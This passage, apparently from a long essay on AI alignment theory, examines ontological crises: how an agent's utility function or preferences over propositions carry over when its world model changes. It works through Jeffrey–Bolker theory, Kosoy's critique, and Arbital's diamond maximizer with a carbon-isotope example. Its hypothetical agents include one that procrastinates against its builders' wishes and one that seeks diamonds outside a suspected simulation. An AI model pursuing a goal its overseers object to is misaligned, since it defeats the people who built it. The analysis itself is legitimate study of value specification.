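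The agent waits forever only if the payoff keeps growing. If it levelled off, the gain from waiting another day would shrink until a 2 per cent doubt outweighed it. Demski still considered the failure serious. From the agent's point of view, it has examined its own decision-making as well as it can, but the people who built it might strongly object to its behaviour. He hoped to work out how they could give it feedback that would prevent the mistake.

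### Kosoy's review

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, was the reviewer who found only "some hint of a solution" in Jeffrey and Bolker. Her review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* is the most thorough criticism of its argument. She shared Demski's complaint about ontology and thought it more natural to state preferences in terms of the things the agent cares about, such as human welfare or paperclips.

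The light and firm presses illustrate Kosoy's complaint that the theory does not say how desirabilities change. Her complaint that it does not specify a language for the propositions is just as important, because an agent whose language has no words for the two kinds of press can't compare them. Kosoy also wanted proofs about how such an agent behaves. She thought Demski expected logical induction to supply all this but had not shown that it could. She offered her own framework, infra-Bayesian physicalism, as a way to keep utility functions.

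Kosoy was less sympathetic to the complaint about computability. She doubted that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions and thought it better to understand the computable ones first. She also questioned how often an agent could compute its expectations when it couldn't compute the underlying utility function. She changed the button example to show that the difficulty can return.

In her version, someone chooses a program at random at the beginning of time by flipping a fair coin for each digit of its code. The button is pressed on day n if and only if the program halts after n steps. The agent can calculate the probability of a press on day n by running, for n steps, every program short enough to matter and adding up the probabilities of those that halt on the last step. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's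 constant, which no program can compute to arbitrary accuracy.

Suppose the programs that halt within the first hundred days have a total probability of 0.3. Then the probability of a press is at least 0.3, and the expected value is at least 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4. Running the programs for longer can raise this lower bound, but the agent never knows how much further it will rise. The agent has the same difficulty with its expectation that the earlier program had with the string of zeros.

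Demski's illustration therefore worked because he chose convenient probabilities. He could still reply that a logical inductor doesn't need the exact expectation, since it always has some price for it and revises that price as it learns more. This is an advantage over a theory that requires the exact number. But nothing guarantees that the price will approach the correct value, for the same reason that nothing stops the procrastinating agent from waiting. Kosoy knew that Demski hoped logical induction would handle such cases, but said she remained unconvinced.

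### Other defences of utility functions

Several commenters thought Demski had attacked an assumption nobody should make, that utility must be computable. One imagined a computer that runs some program and gives its owner one unit of utility if the program ever stops. It seems sensible to want the program to stop, even though no program can work out in general which programs do. This commenter argued that if the brain can't calculate what a person wants, it may be using an approximation, and that is no reason to deny that the person wants it. Another observed that a general can choose the action more likely to win a war without being able to calculate the probability of winning.

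Demski answered the second of these by saying that approximations have to come from somewhere. A program like AlphaGo learns to estimate the value of unfinished Go positions from feedback, which depends on being able to tell who won a finished game. So one might still think the agent has to compute its utility at some point. He agreed that reductive utility is not very tempting once it is written out in full, but still thought it was an easy mistake to make.

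A different defence came from a commenter who argued that Demski had chosen a bad model. If all that matters is whether the button is ever pressed, the utility function needs only two inputs, "pressed" and "never pressed", and is trivial to compute. The hard part is finding the probability of each, which is hard on any theory. Demski replied that the agent can't observe whether the button is ever pressed, only whether it has been pressed so far, so a model with two worlds is too small to represent what the agent sees. The commenter answered that Savage's theory already allows the consequences an agent values to differ from the states it has beliefs about. Demski found this separation odd, because an agent in Savage's theory can't have beliefs about which things count as consequences and which as states.

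Kosoy's random program supports the commenter on one point, because the agent fails there because of the probability. If the agent discovers that presses can be light or firm, the two-input function gives 10 to both, because it depends only on whether a press occurs. The new values are then determined as well as defined, whereas the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms do not determine them. Whether they are faithful to the agent's original values depends on whether it really cared only about the press or had just never thought about how hard to push. A function whose inputs are "pressed" and "never pressed" assigns value to propositions, so the commenter had already given up the complete physical worlds that Demski was arguing against.

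The exchange led Demski to concede that he had not made a very good case against utility functions, only shown that there might be a more useful alternative to one particular view that includes them. He still maintained, though he had not proved it, that the space of agents with computable values is larger if value attaches to propositions. It is a separate mathematical question whether every preference ordering on propositions can be represented by a utility function.

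Another commenter complained that the Jeffrey–Bolker theory does not resemble how people think. They said people consider what is likely to happen and how good it would be, which sounds more like averaging over outcomes. Demski replied that an agent can't be expected to imagine Savage's outcomes in full detail. If we restrict Savage's theory to small worlds instead, we need to explain how an agent extends a small world that turns out to be inadequate, and how its different small worlds fit together. Demski thought the result would look much like Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, with simple and detailed descriptions constrained to agree. The commenter was not persuaded that detail is an obstacle, since we can understand the function x² without imagining every number. In any case, requiring descriptions to agree would not determine the values of a light press and a firm press.

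The disagreement that matters most for ontological crises began with a proposal to keep utility in the ontology where the agent first stated it. The agent would treat new physics as a more detailed account of how the old objects behave. A person who cares about people would still care about them after learning particle physics, and would use the physics only to predict what happens to them. This works very well for the original goal in the corridor, because the right end still exists. It works less well when an old object has two successors, as the second cell does.

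Demski objected that people don't have a single ontology for their values. They may see the same situation through both classical economics and a "hippie" outlook, and because these mostly describe different things, a weighted average would not reconcile them. He thought someone would have to do philosophical work to combine the values, and that this work might never be finished. His opponent asked why a theory of rational agents should reconcile them at all. Human preferences are only partly coherent and change over time, and on this view an AI system would have to learn how they change as a fact about people, because it could not derive this from principles of rationality. Either way, an agent that has just replaced its ontology needs more than coherent expectations to know what to want.

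## One preference ordering with two utility functions

An agent can keep its utility in its original ontology, as Demski's opponent proposed, only if it has a utility function. The Jeffrey–Bolker theory starts from a ranking of propositions, which usually doesn't determine how probable and how desirable each one is. Two agents can rank every proposition in the same order even though one considers a disaster fairly likely and moderately bad, while the other considers it very unlikely and far worse. It is then unclear whether either agent has a utility function that it must carry into a new ontology, or only preferences that several utility functions describe equally well.

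### What a ranking leaves open

Bolker's uniqueness theorem, which Broome states alongside the existence theorem, describes exactly how much freedom there is. Suppose P and U represent an agent's preferences over a complete, atomless algebra. Another pair, P′ and U′, represents the same preferences if and only if there are four numbers a, b, c and d such that, for every proposition X except the necessarily false one,

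P′(X) = P(X)(cU(X) + d)

U′(X) = (aU(X) + b) / (cU(X) + d).

The numbers a, b, c and d must meet three conditions. First, ad − bc must be positive, so that the more desirable of two propositions stays more desirable. Second, cU(T) + d must equal 1, where T is the necessarily true proposition, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Third, cU(X) + d must be positive for every X, so that no proposition gets a zero or negative probability. If c is 0, then d is 1 and the change only resets the unit and the zero point of utility, as when we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. If c is not 0, the probabilities change too.

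Take a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.1 and d = 1, and suppose that exactly one of three propositions, A, B and C, is true. The table lists these propositions and their combinations from best to worst.

| Proposition | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 4 | 0.35 | 2.86 |
| A or B | 0.75 | 1.33 | 0.85 | 1.18 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A or C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B or C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
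| B or C | 0.75 | −1.33 | 0.65 | −1.54 |
| C | 0.25 | −4 | 0.15 | −6.67 |

Every disjunction keeps its rank, including the three-way tie in the middle, because the product of probability and desirability is the same in both descriptions (1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C). The desirability of a disjunction is the sum of its products divided by the sum of its probabilities, and the new probabilities still add up correctly.

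The two descriptions can differ much more than this. If no proposition is worse than C, any c below 0.25 is allowed. With c = 0.24, C has a probability of 0.01 and a desirability of −100, while A has a probability of 0.49 and a desirability of 2.04. Which proposition is more likely can also depend on the description, since A and C are equally likely under P, but A is more than twice as likely as C under P′. This comparison is guaranteed to stay the same only for equally desirable propositions, such as B and "A or C", because the formula multiplies both probabilities by the same factor.

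A gamble on a fair coin that makes A true if it lands heads and C true if it lands tails would distinguish the two descriptions. Under U, the gamble is worth 0, the same as B. Under U′, it is worth 0.5 × 2.86 − 0.5 × 6.67 = −1.90, so B is better. But the algebra contains only the disjunction "A or C", not this gamble. Under P′, if the disjunction is true, there is a 70 per cent chance that A is the one that is true, so its value is again 0. Bolker and Jeffrey explained that other theories constrain the numbers more tightly because they require preferences among such gambles.

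Bolker (1998) explained this geometrically in *The Logic of Decision*, his notes for a talk honouring Jeffrey. Probability is additive, and so is the product of probability and desirability. Any weighted combination of the two is therefore additive, and the preferences do not determine which combination is the probability. If only one combination (apart from its scale) is positive for every proposition, we get the classic kind of uniqueness, but if a range of them is, we get the kind in the table, which Bolker called "weird".

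The freedom disappears when desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit. If T has a desirability of 0, then d is 1. With c = 0.01, a proposition with a desirability of −101 would have a negative probability, and with c = −0.01, so would a proposition with a desirability of 101. For any nonzero c, however small, some proposition violates the third condition, so c must be 0. The probabilities are then unique, and only the unit and zero of utility can still be chosen freely.

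Most other theories exclude such preferences, because one could construct a gamble of infinite value by assigning small probabilities to ever better prizes. The Jeffrey–Bolker theory allows them because it has no such gambles. If desirability is unlimited in only one direction, a suitable choice of c makes it limited in both, so unlimited desirability need not mean that anything is extremely good or bad. Broome could not find a simple way to recognise the preferences that remove the freedom. They have no best or worst proposition, but the same is true of other preferences. Jeffrey gave an exact condition, which Broome found "intuitively opaque".

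### Recovering a function on points

Demski's commenters left open whether an agent that values propositions must also have a utility function on worlds. Under Bolker's conditions on the algebra and the preferences, such a function always exists, although the agent may never have thought about it.

To find it, we represent the algebra as a measure space, a set of points in which each proposition corresponds to a region, as in the earlier example of a point that falls somewhere on a line. Each region has a probability P(X) and a product v(X) = P(X)U(X). A region of probability zero corresponds to the necessarily false proposition, so its product is also zero. The Radon–Nikodym theorem therefore guarantees a function u on the points whose integral over each region, weighted by probability, equals v(X). The desirability of a proposition is then the average of u over its region.

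Suppose the point on the line is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent assigns desirability 4(s² + st + t²) to its falling between s and t. To find the utility of the location 0.5, we take smaller and smaller intervals around it.

| Interval | Desirability |
|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 3.04 |
| 0.49 to 0.51 | 3.0004 |
| 0.499 to 0.501 | 3.000004 |

The values approach 3. Taking the same limit at every location x gives u(x) = 12x², and the average of u over any interval is the agent's desirability for that interval.

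Changing u at 0.5 alone would not change any of the agent's preferences, so Demski was right that the agent needs no opinion about complete worlds. But it doesn't follow that there is no utility function on them. The recovered function may not be computable, as the example of the button that can be put off forever showed. It also isn't unique, because each pair of P and U yields its own function. The result doesn't cover a logical inductor, because a logical inductor's prices need not satisfy the averaging formula on any particular day.

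This matters for the claim that states cause ontological crises. The points in the construction depend on a particular algebra. If the agent learns to distinguish red landing places from blue ones, u has no separate values for "0.5 and red" and "0.5 and blue". An agent whose utility function was defined on those locations from the start has the same problem. The two formulations are interchangeable before the discovery, so neither can contain information about the new distinction that the other lacks.

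### Utility as a quantity or as a description

A utility function can describe an agent's preferences without the agent having that function. On a realist reading, utility is a quantity that exists in the agent and helps to produce its preferences. De Blanc's temperature machine is the clearest case, because its builders put a utility function into it. On a representational reading, only the preferences are real, and probability and utility are a convenient way to summarise them. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, calls this reading orthodox and attributes it to Savage and Jeffrey.

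The philosopher Lyle Zynda pointed out in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* how much the summary depends on convention. Preferences that fit ordinary probabilities also fit degrees of belief that violate the laws of probability, if we change the rule that combines belief with utility. For example, the cook is 90 per cent sure that the sixth egg is good. Zynda's transformation multiplies each probability by 9 and adds 1, so the cook now believes "good" to degree 9.1 and "rotten" to degree 1.9. For each state, the new rule multiplies the degree of belief by the utility and then subtracts the utility. The bowl gets 9.1 × 10 − 10 = 81, and the saucer gets (9.1 × 9 − 9) + (1.9 × 7 − 7) = 79.2. These are nine times the old values of 9 and 8.8, so the cook's choices are the same.

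Zynda concluded that such descriptions are notational variants, and that the only real features of a person's beliefs are those that all the descriptions share. On his view, it can be a fact that someone thinks A more likely than B, but not that they think A much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, objected that this leaves out too much. People decide instantly whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but they have to think when the choice is between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. The natural explanation is that the difference in likelihood is large in the first case and small in the second.

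Bolker's theorem makes the objection stronger. Zynda's transformation preserves the order of likelihood, but the one in the table does not, and it uses the ordinary averaging formula. If only the features common to all descriptions were real, it would not even be a fact that the agent considers A and C equally likely.

A realist can allow some changes of notation without allowing all of them. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a recent draft, compares Zynda's transformation to measuring length on a different scale. It proposes that two descriptions are equivalent if we can translate beliefs and utilities each by its own rule and get the same preferences. Zynda's description meets this condition because 9p + 1 depends only on p. A description that shifts weight from the probability of a state to the utility of what happens there does not, even if the preferences stay the same.

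By this test, the two descriptions in the table are different too. A and C both have probability 0.25 but become 0.35 and 0.15, so no function of the probability alone could produce the new numbers. The two descriptions represent different states of mind that result in the same ranking.

Meacham and Weisberg argued that we cannot learn what is in an agent's mind from representation theorems. We can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but that doesn't make it one. If Sherlock Holmes took on Moriarty's beliefs and utilities but somehow kept his own preferences, the theorem would assign him the same numbers as before. They also argued that defining utility as whatever the theorem delivers makes decision theory trivial, because anyone with such utilities maximises expected utility by definition, so the advice to do so never requires anyone to act differently.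 Bradley (2004) had complained, in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, that decision theorists confuse justifying claims about rational belief and desire with measuring them. A realist could accept Bolker's theorem as a measuring method while conceding that preferences alone provide too few measurements.

The realist reading also has a difficulty, since people may not have a quantity of the right kind. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. Meacham and Weisberg cited this and a large body of psychological experiments as evidence that people do not maximise expected utility. One could rescue the theory by supposing that people love bargains on cheap things, but then utility would include every impulse that affects behaviour and would no longer represent what people value. Meacham and Weisberg thought that belief and desire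 are everyday notions that psychologists still have to make precise, and did not conclude that they are unreal.

Easwaran starts from probability and utility and derives from them what an agent ought to prefer. His construction begins with the limited principle that one act is better than another if it dominates it, and then adds cases in which the agent ought to be indifferent. If an agent ought to prefer X to Y and be indifferent between Y and Z, it ought to prefer X to Z. Each addition must be compatible with the preferences already established. With some natural assumptions, the result includes all the preferences of ordinary expected utility theory. This explains why an agent should have those preferences, which a theory that begins with preferences can't do. But the construction uses the utilities the agent already has, and it offers no way to find utilities for outcomes the agent has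 just discovered.

### An ontological crisis on each reading

On the realist reading, an agent in an ontological crisis still has its utility function and must translate the function's domain, as de Blanc tried to do with φ. This has the advantage of giving the new values something to be faithful to. It also requires the agent to have one particular utility function, because translating two utility functions that represent the same preferences may give different results.

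If φ matches a newly discovered state half to A and half to C, an agent with utility function U values the new state at 0 and is indifferent between it and B. An agent with utility function U′ values it at −1.90 and prefers B. Before the discovery, the two agents ranked every proposition alike. The translation treats them differently because, like the coin, it averages utilities using weights that come from neither agent's beliefs. The agents also disagree about probabilities, so de Blanc's procedure might give them different φs, but nothing in the procedure makes that difference cancel the difference in their utilities.

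The builders of a machine can avoid this problem by looking up which function they installed. For other agents, we can ask about beliefs separately. *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter that extends Bolker's result, starts from a ranking of propositions by likelihood as well as a ranking by preference. Together, the two rankings determine a unique probability and leave only the unit and zero of utility open. In the table, one comparison is enough, because A and C are equally likely only if c is 0. The chapter justifies the likelihood ranking by arguing that the laws of rational belief should not be reduced to the laws of rational desire. Adding this ranking means giving up the view that only preferences are real.

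On the representational reading, the agent has no utility function to translate. It has a ranking of the old propositions and needs a ranking of the new ones, and we can calculate a utility function afterwards if we want one. The two agents in the last example were one agent under two descriptions, so we don't have to choose which utility function to translate. But the agent still has to rank the new state against B, and as with warm and cool days, its old preferences do not determine how.

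The agent could also leave some comparisons open. Bolker's axioms require a complete ranking, but Easwaran allows an agent to have neither a preference nor indifference between some acts, such as a life in the army and a life in the priesthood. An agent that has just learned to distinguish warm dry days from cool ones could keep its preference for dry weather over rain and have no preference yet between warm and cool. This avoids inventing a value, but it gives the agent no guidance when it has to choose between the two.

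The Holmes and Moriarty example raises a problem for both readings. Suppose two machines in de Blanc's corridor both prefer to be in the second cell, but one machine's program counts from the left end and the other's from the right. The machines have the same preferences and the same utility function, yet they go to different cells once the corridor has five cells.

If only preferences are real, the machines had the same values until the corridor turned out to be longer. A realist can say that their values always differed, but only by identifying those values with the programs rather than the functions they compute. If a third machine stored its goal as a list of four numbers, its builders could inspect the list and still not know where the machine should go in the longer corridor.

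## A diamond maximizer learns that carbon has isotopes

In de Blanc's corridor of a few cells, a discovery splits a goal such as "stand in the second cell" into two. Writers on ontology identification more often discuss a machine whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. In this example, the machine learns only that diamonds come in more than one kind, and nothing it values disappears, so attaching value to propositions ought to help most here.

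### Counting carbon atoms

The example comes from Arbital, a website where the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explained open problems in his field. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* sets the task of writing a program that, given enormous computing power, would turn as much of the universe as it could into diamond. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. The goal is deliberately simple, so that any remaining difficulty can't come from the complexity of human values.

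Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* tries to build a diamond maximizer from AIXI. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that predict its sensory inputs, and there is no general way to find the diamonds inside an arbitrary program. The article therefore considers a variant, AIXI-atomic, whose hypotheses are all simulations of universes in which atoms have no inner parts. Each carbon atom is represented by the label 6 and a list of the atoms it bonds to. The utility function counts the atoms labelled 6 that are bonded to exactly four others labelled 6. It is defined for every universe that the agent can consider.

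The agent then runs experiments that reveal protons and neutrons. In a nuclear model, a state of the world is an arrangement of protons, neutrons and electrons. These states contain no list of labelled atoms, which the utility function needs as input, so the function is undefined for them, like that of de Blanc's temperature machine.

What the agent does next depends on how the programmers dealt with such cases. If AIXI-atomic can't consider nuclear universes at all, it will look for the simplest atomic universe that explains the experiments. That universe probably contains a gigantic computer, built from atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. The agent will then try to make diamonds in the universe outside the computer.

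A technical tutorial on LessWrong describes another version, in which the agent can consider nuclear universes but its utility function returns 0 for them. Suppose this agent assigns a probability of 99.9999 per cent to nuclear physics and one in a million to the gigantic computer. Building a factory that makes a million diamonds has an expected utility of 0, because the factory contains nothing labelled 6 if nuclear physics is true and is only part of the simulation if the computer exists. The agent prefers a plan that would create 1,000 diamonds outside the computer, which has an expected utility of 0.001.

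*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes the same failure in a machine that learns its goal from examples. Its programmers think of matter as made of atoms, label possible outcomes by how much diamond they contain, and write a tool that finds the atoms in the machine's model. When the machine switches to a nuclear model, the tool may find no carbon. The machine is then indifferent between all the outcomes it considers likely, so its behavior depends on the tiny probabilities it still gives to other possibilities.

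A utility function that returns 0 for every nuclear universe still gives the agent one definite value for each option, but those values are not faithful to what the programmers wanted, which was diamonds. They would like the machine to conclude that carbon atoms are nuclei with six protons and keep maximizing diamond. Yudkowsky called this "utility rebinding" and knew of no candidate formula for it. Soares suggested that a machine might reinterpret its training examples whenever it found a better model, but thought that this would require new ideas.

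### The same discovery in propositions

An agent that values propositions avoids the first part of the problem. It can value a diamond as Demski's agent valued a table, and keep doing so after it learns about protons. The LessWrong tutorial similarly suggests that a realistic agent would have a model with several levels, and would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry. It might then care about "that sparkly hard stuff", whatever the lower levels turned out to contain. According to the tutorial, nobody had worked out how probabilities should behave in such a model. Demski proposes putting the propositions of every level into one algebra.

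Suppose the agent has no trouble recognising diamonds under the new physics, and "there is a diamond" has a desirability of 10. The agent now learns that all carbon atoms have six protons but can differ in their number of neutrons. Carbon-12 has six and carbon-13 has seven. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume there is at most one diamond and it consists of a single isotope, although real diamonds contain both. The agent thinks a diamond has a 99 per cent chance of being carbon-12 and a 1 per cent chance of being carbon-13.

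This change is a refinement, since it divides an old proposition into finer ones. If the desirability of "there is a diamond" stays at 10, the desirabilities x of a carbon-12 diamond and y of a carbon-13 diamond must satisfy

0.99x + 0.01y = 10.

Many pairs of numbers do, as they did for warm and cool days. The table shows three of these pairs and what happens if the agent later comes to believe that half of all diamonds are carbon-13.

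| Agent | Carbon-12 diamond | Carbon-13 diamond | "There is a diamond" if 1% are carbon-13 | "There is a diamond" if 50% are carbon-13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to isotopes | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Favours carbon-12 | 10.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 5.1 |
| Favours carbon-13 | 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 500 |

As long as carbon-13 is rare, the three agents agree about every proposition in the old algebra. If they all value an emerald at 8, they all prefer a diamond, and no choice between the two could reveal how they differ. When the share of carbon-13 rises to one half, the agent that favours carbon-12 starts to prefer the emerald, even though its tastes have not changed. The old preferences of the agent that favours carbon-13 make sense because it regarded a diamond as a 1 per cent chance of a prize worth 1,000.

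The equation is equivalent to y = 1,000 − 99x, so lowering x by 1 raises y by 99. If x is 11, y is −89, and the agent strongly prefers to avoid carbon-13 diamonds. The old value of 10 therefore constrains the value of the common isotope much more tightly than that of the rare one. If we assumed that y is between 0 and 20, x would have to be between 9.90 and 10.10, but that would add a judgment about carbon-13 that the agent didn't have before.

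A defender of utility functions on states can get the same equation by dividing each old state according to the isotope and requiring the probability-weighted average of the new utilities to equal the old one. The solutions are the same, including the strange ones. Propositions still have an advantage, because the averaging formula is part of the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, whereas the defender of states has to add it. The agent that values propositions also still has a value for "there is a diamond" while it decides how to value the isotopes. If it has to choose between a diamond and an emerald and can't tell which isotope it would get, it can choose as it did before.

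### Giving both isotopes the same value

The simplest way to choose one solution is to give each new kind the value of the original kind, which makes both isotopes worth 10. A carbon-12 diamond is then worth 10 however many isotopes the agent knows of. Equal probabilities, by contrast, depend on the number of isotopes, so carbon-12 gets one half when the agent knows of two and one third when it knows of three.

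Another argument for equal values concerns the order in which the agent learns things. Suppose one agent first learns that carbon-13 exists and is rare, and then that half of all diamonds contain it. Another agent learns both facts at once. If the second agent keeps 10 as the value of a diamond, its equation is 0.5x + 0.5y = 10. The values 10.1 and 0.1 satisfy the first agent's equation but not this one. Only x = y = 10 satisfies both equations, so these are the only values both agents could adopt.

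This apparent proof that the isotopes should have equal values assumes its conclusion. If a diamond must be worth 10 whatever its share of carbon-13, then the isotope can't matter. An agent that cares about isotopes should value a diamond differently when that share changes. The order of learning matters to such an agent because it settled its tastes while it held particular beliefs.

The rule can also conflict with preferences the agent already has. Carbon-14, which has eight neutrons, is radioactive, and half of any quantity turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. Arbital defines the diamond maximizer's utility as the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded to four others, so a machine with this goal already has a reason to prefer carbon-12, which is stable. A manufacturer who uses diamonds to cool electronics also has a reason to prefer nearly pure carbon-12, because it conducts heat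 better than ordinary diamond.

In these cases, we can work out the value of the new propositions from the values of old ones, such as "the diamond lasts a million years" or "the device stays cool". The equation for isotopes allows so many answers only because it uses a single old proposition. Carbon-13 is harder because it is stable, like carbon-12, and an agent that simply wants diamonds may not care about any of the differences between them. Valuing the two equally is a sensible default, but the old preferences do not require it.

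### Rescuing the old goal

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky gave the more general advice that if X turns out to consist of Y, we should by default feel about Y as we felt about X. The name comes from "saving the phenomena", the rule that a new theory in astronomy must still predict the familiar sunrise. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake, and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They might conclude in despair that warmth doesn't exist. Yudkowsky pointed out that this conclusion is a judgment about value, because physics doesn't imply that heat is worthless unless it is fundamental.

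Yudkowsky did not claim that consistency requires this. A person who has stopped caring about warmth and a person who cares about moving particles are both consistent, and neither has a reason to become like the other. But someone who has just learned the physics and is still confused has to become one or the other. For that case, he appealed to the intuition that it isn't sensible to end up as an agent whose utility is zero everywhere.

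This is a good reason to reject the utility function that returns 0 for every nuclear universe, but it's much less helpful for choosing between the agents in the table, since all of them value something. To apply the advice, we have to say what carbon consists of. The tutorial on LessWrong mentions two possible answers, "nuclei with six protons" and "nuclei with six protons and six neutrons". With the first answer, both isotopes are worth 10. With the second, a carbon-13 diamond is not a real diamond. If that makes it worth 0, a carbon-12 diamond must be worth 10/0.99, or about 10.10.

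Yudkowsky anticipated cases like this. He imagined people who value the "heat" of chili peppers and of a fireplace as one thing, then learn that they are different. He thought both should keep their value by default, though the discovery might change how people feel about one of them. He gave no rule for when it should. He suggested asking what you would have grown up valuing if you had always known the truth. Someone who grew up knowing about isotopes would probably want diamonds without asking which isotope they contained. But that is a prediction about humans, and a machine that had always known about neutrons could be any of the three agents, depending on who programmed it.

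Yudkowsky also discussed people who value something because of a false theory. Suppose they first liked warmth, then believed that warmth was a fluid called caloric, and so came to value caloric. When they learn that caloric doesn't exist, they should go back to their feelings about warmth and connect those to the true theory, rather than look for the most similar thing in physics, which might be electricity. The programmers of a diamond maximizer could do something similar by asking why they wanted diamonds, but the machine has only its count of objects labelled 6.

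For this reason, Arbital recommends that a machine with several candidate goals ask its programmers rather than pursue a weighted mixture. In the corridor, it would have asked which cell they meant instead of giving the middle one a value of 0.503. But the machine may have learned that programmers are beings made of carbon atoms, and so be unable to find any programmers in its new model. A commenter replied that if the machine learned what a programmer is from experience, it can use the same method again under the new physics.

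Even if the machine finds its programmers, they may never have thought about isotopes. Arbital's definition of a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons avoids the question, but only someone who already knows about neutrons could write it. Programmers who believed that atoms had no parts would have to form a new preference when the machine asked them. Yudkowsky compared this to deciding how much we should care about chimpanzees. Someone who has met only human beings and rocks can easily tell persons from things. If they then learn that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of them, they could know every relevant fact about chimpanzee brains and still have to decide how much chimpanzees matter.

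### Preferences that can be completed

Bradley wanted a decision theory for people who have not considered every possibility and do not have an opinion about everything. He based it on preferences that are "coherently extendable". Roughly, an incomplete set of preferences is acceptable if at least one complete ranking agrees with all of them and satisfies the axioms. This condition rules out some responses to the discovery of isotopes. For example, the agent can't prefer a diamond to an emerald while preferring an emerald to both a carbon-12 diamond and a carbon-13 diamond. No complete ranking that satisfies the axioms contains all three preferences, because a diamond must rank between its two kinds.

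But all three agents in the table satisfy the condition, since each completes the same old preferences, so the condition doesn't determine which one to choose. We could instead have the agent rely only on preferences that every acceptable completion shares. It would still prefer a diamond to an emerald. But if a jeweller told it that the diamond was carbon-12, it would no longer have a preference, because the agent that favours carbon-13 values that diamond at 0. Before it learned about isotopes, it would have taken the same diamond. Learning more about each diamond would leave it unable to choose any of them.

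It must therefore form some new attitudes. Bradley treated forming attitudes as a change that the usual accounts of learning from evidence don't cover, and he thought a theory of rationality could make only a modest contribution to it. His principles restrict which beliefs and desires a person may combine, but they don't determine what a person should value. If he is right, the Jeffrey–Bolker theory isn't defective for allowing all three agents. But then the theory hasn't removed the ontological crisis either, because the agent still has to decide whether isotopes matter.

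### Whether the isotopes were already in the algebra

Someone who defines utility over propositions might object that the example is not a proper Jeffrey–Bolker problem, because Bolker's algebra is atomless and "there is a diamond" could always be divided into finer propositions. But those finer propositions may not have included any about isotopes.

If they did, the agent had already ranked a carbon-12 diamond against a carbon-13 diamond, and it can only discover how common each is. As in the corridor, this foresight would help an agent with a utility function on states just as much.

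The algebra could have been atomless even without the isotopes, because its propositions need not divide in every possible way. The agent might have divided diamonds by weight into those under a gram and those over a gram, then divided each group again, and so on forever, without using the concept of a neutron. When it learns about neutrons, every range of weights splits into carbon-12 and carbon-13. This creates a new algebra, which Bolker's theorem does not connect to the old one. The same is true if the agent had thought of carbon-13 but was certain that it didn't exist, because the axioms exclude propositions of probability zero.

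The defender could reply that the agent already had a view of isotopes before the discovery, in the form of a disposition. A person who would have shrugged at an explanation of isotopes last year arguably didn't care about them then. This is a plausible account of what would make the new values faithful. But the ranking of old propositions doesn't include the disposition, just as we couldn't tell from the preferences of the two machines in the corridor which end each one counted from.

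## New possibilities that change old probabilities: the film and the surprise party

The calculations for the diamond maximizer assumed that learning about isotopes did not change the agent's other beliefs, but discoveries often do. Desirabilities are averages weighted by probability, so if a discovery makes one old proposition more likely relative to another, the desirability of "one or the other" changes even though the agent's tastes are the same. An account of how values should survive a change of ontology therefore also needs a rule for probabilities.

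Philosophers and economists study such discoveries as awareness growth, the process of coming to think of possibilities one had not considered. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, use the example of a trip to the cinema. A viewer who doesn't know which foreign film is showing tonight expects a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. She may then notice that the language could be easy or difficult. This is a refinement, like the discovery of isotopes. Or she may realise that the film could be a drama, which is an expansion, because it adds a possibility compatible with none of the old ones.

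### Keeping the old ratios

In Bayesian theory, an agent who learns that a proposition is true updates her probabilities by conditionalisation. If the viewer learns that the film is not a thriller, she gives thrillers a probability of zero and scales up the probabilities of the remaining possibilities, keeping their ratios the same. This rule only removes possibilities. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) proposes a counterpart for discoveries that add them, in which the agent scales down the old probabilities to make room, again keeping their ratios. If the viewer gave a thriller and a comedy a probability of 0.5 each and now gives a drama 0.2, the other two get 0.4 each.

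Steele and Stefánsson state Reverse Bayesianism as the principle that any two incompatible old propositions must keep the ratio of their probabilities. They apply it only to basic propositions, which contain no "and", "or" or "not". Otherwise, "thriller" and "not a thriller" would also have to keep their ratio, and the viewer could never make room for dramas by lowering the probability of a thriller.

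Karni and Vierø derived the rule from a theory of choice in which a state specifies the consequence of every available act. If there are two medicines and each can cure or fail, there are four states. If a patient discovers that either medicine may also cause a side effect, there are nine. Suppose she gave the original four states probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and now gives the five new states a total of 0.2. Under the rule, her probabilities for the original states become 0.32, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08. If a third medicine appears instead, there are eight states, because each of the original four splits in two. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later extended the model to discoveries that also rule out some of the old states.

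The model also covers utilities, through an axiom called invariant risk preferences. It requires the agent to rank lotteries (gambles with known chances) the same way before and after a discovery. If the patient considered partial relief as good as a 60 per cent chance of a complete cure, she must still do so. The axiom therefore determines the utilities of old consequences but not that of the side effect, which was in none of the lotteries she had ranked, so she has to form a new preference. Karni and Vierø noted that a new consequence may also change how the agent ranks old acts, since two medicines that seemed equally good may differ once she learns that one of them can cause the side effect.

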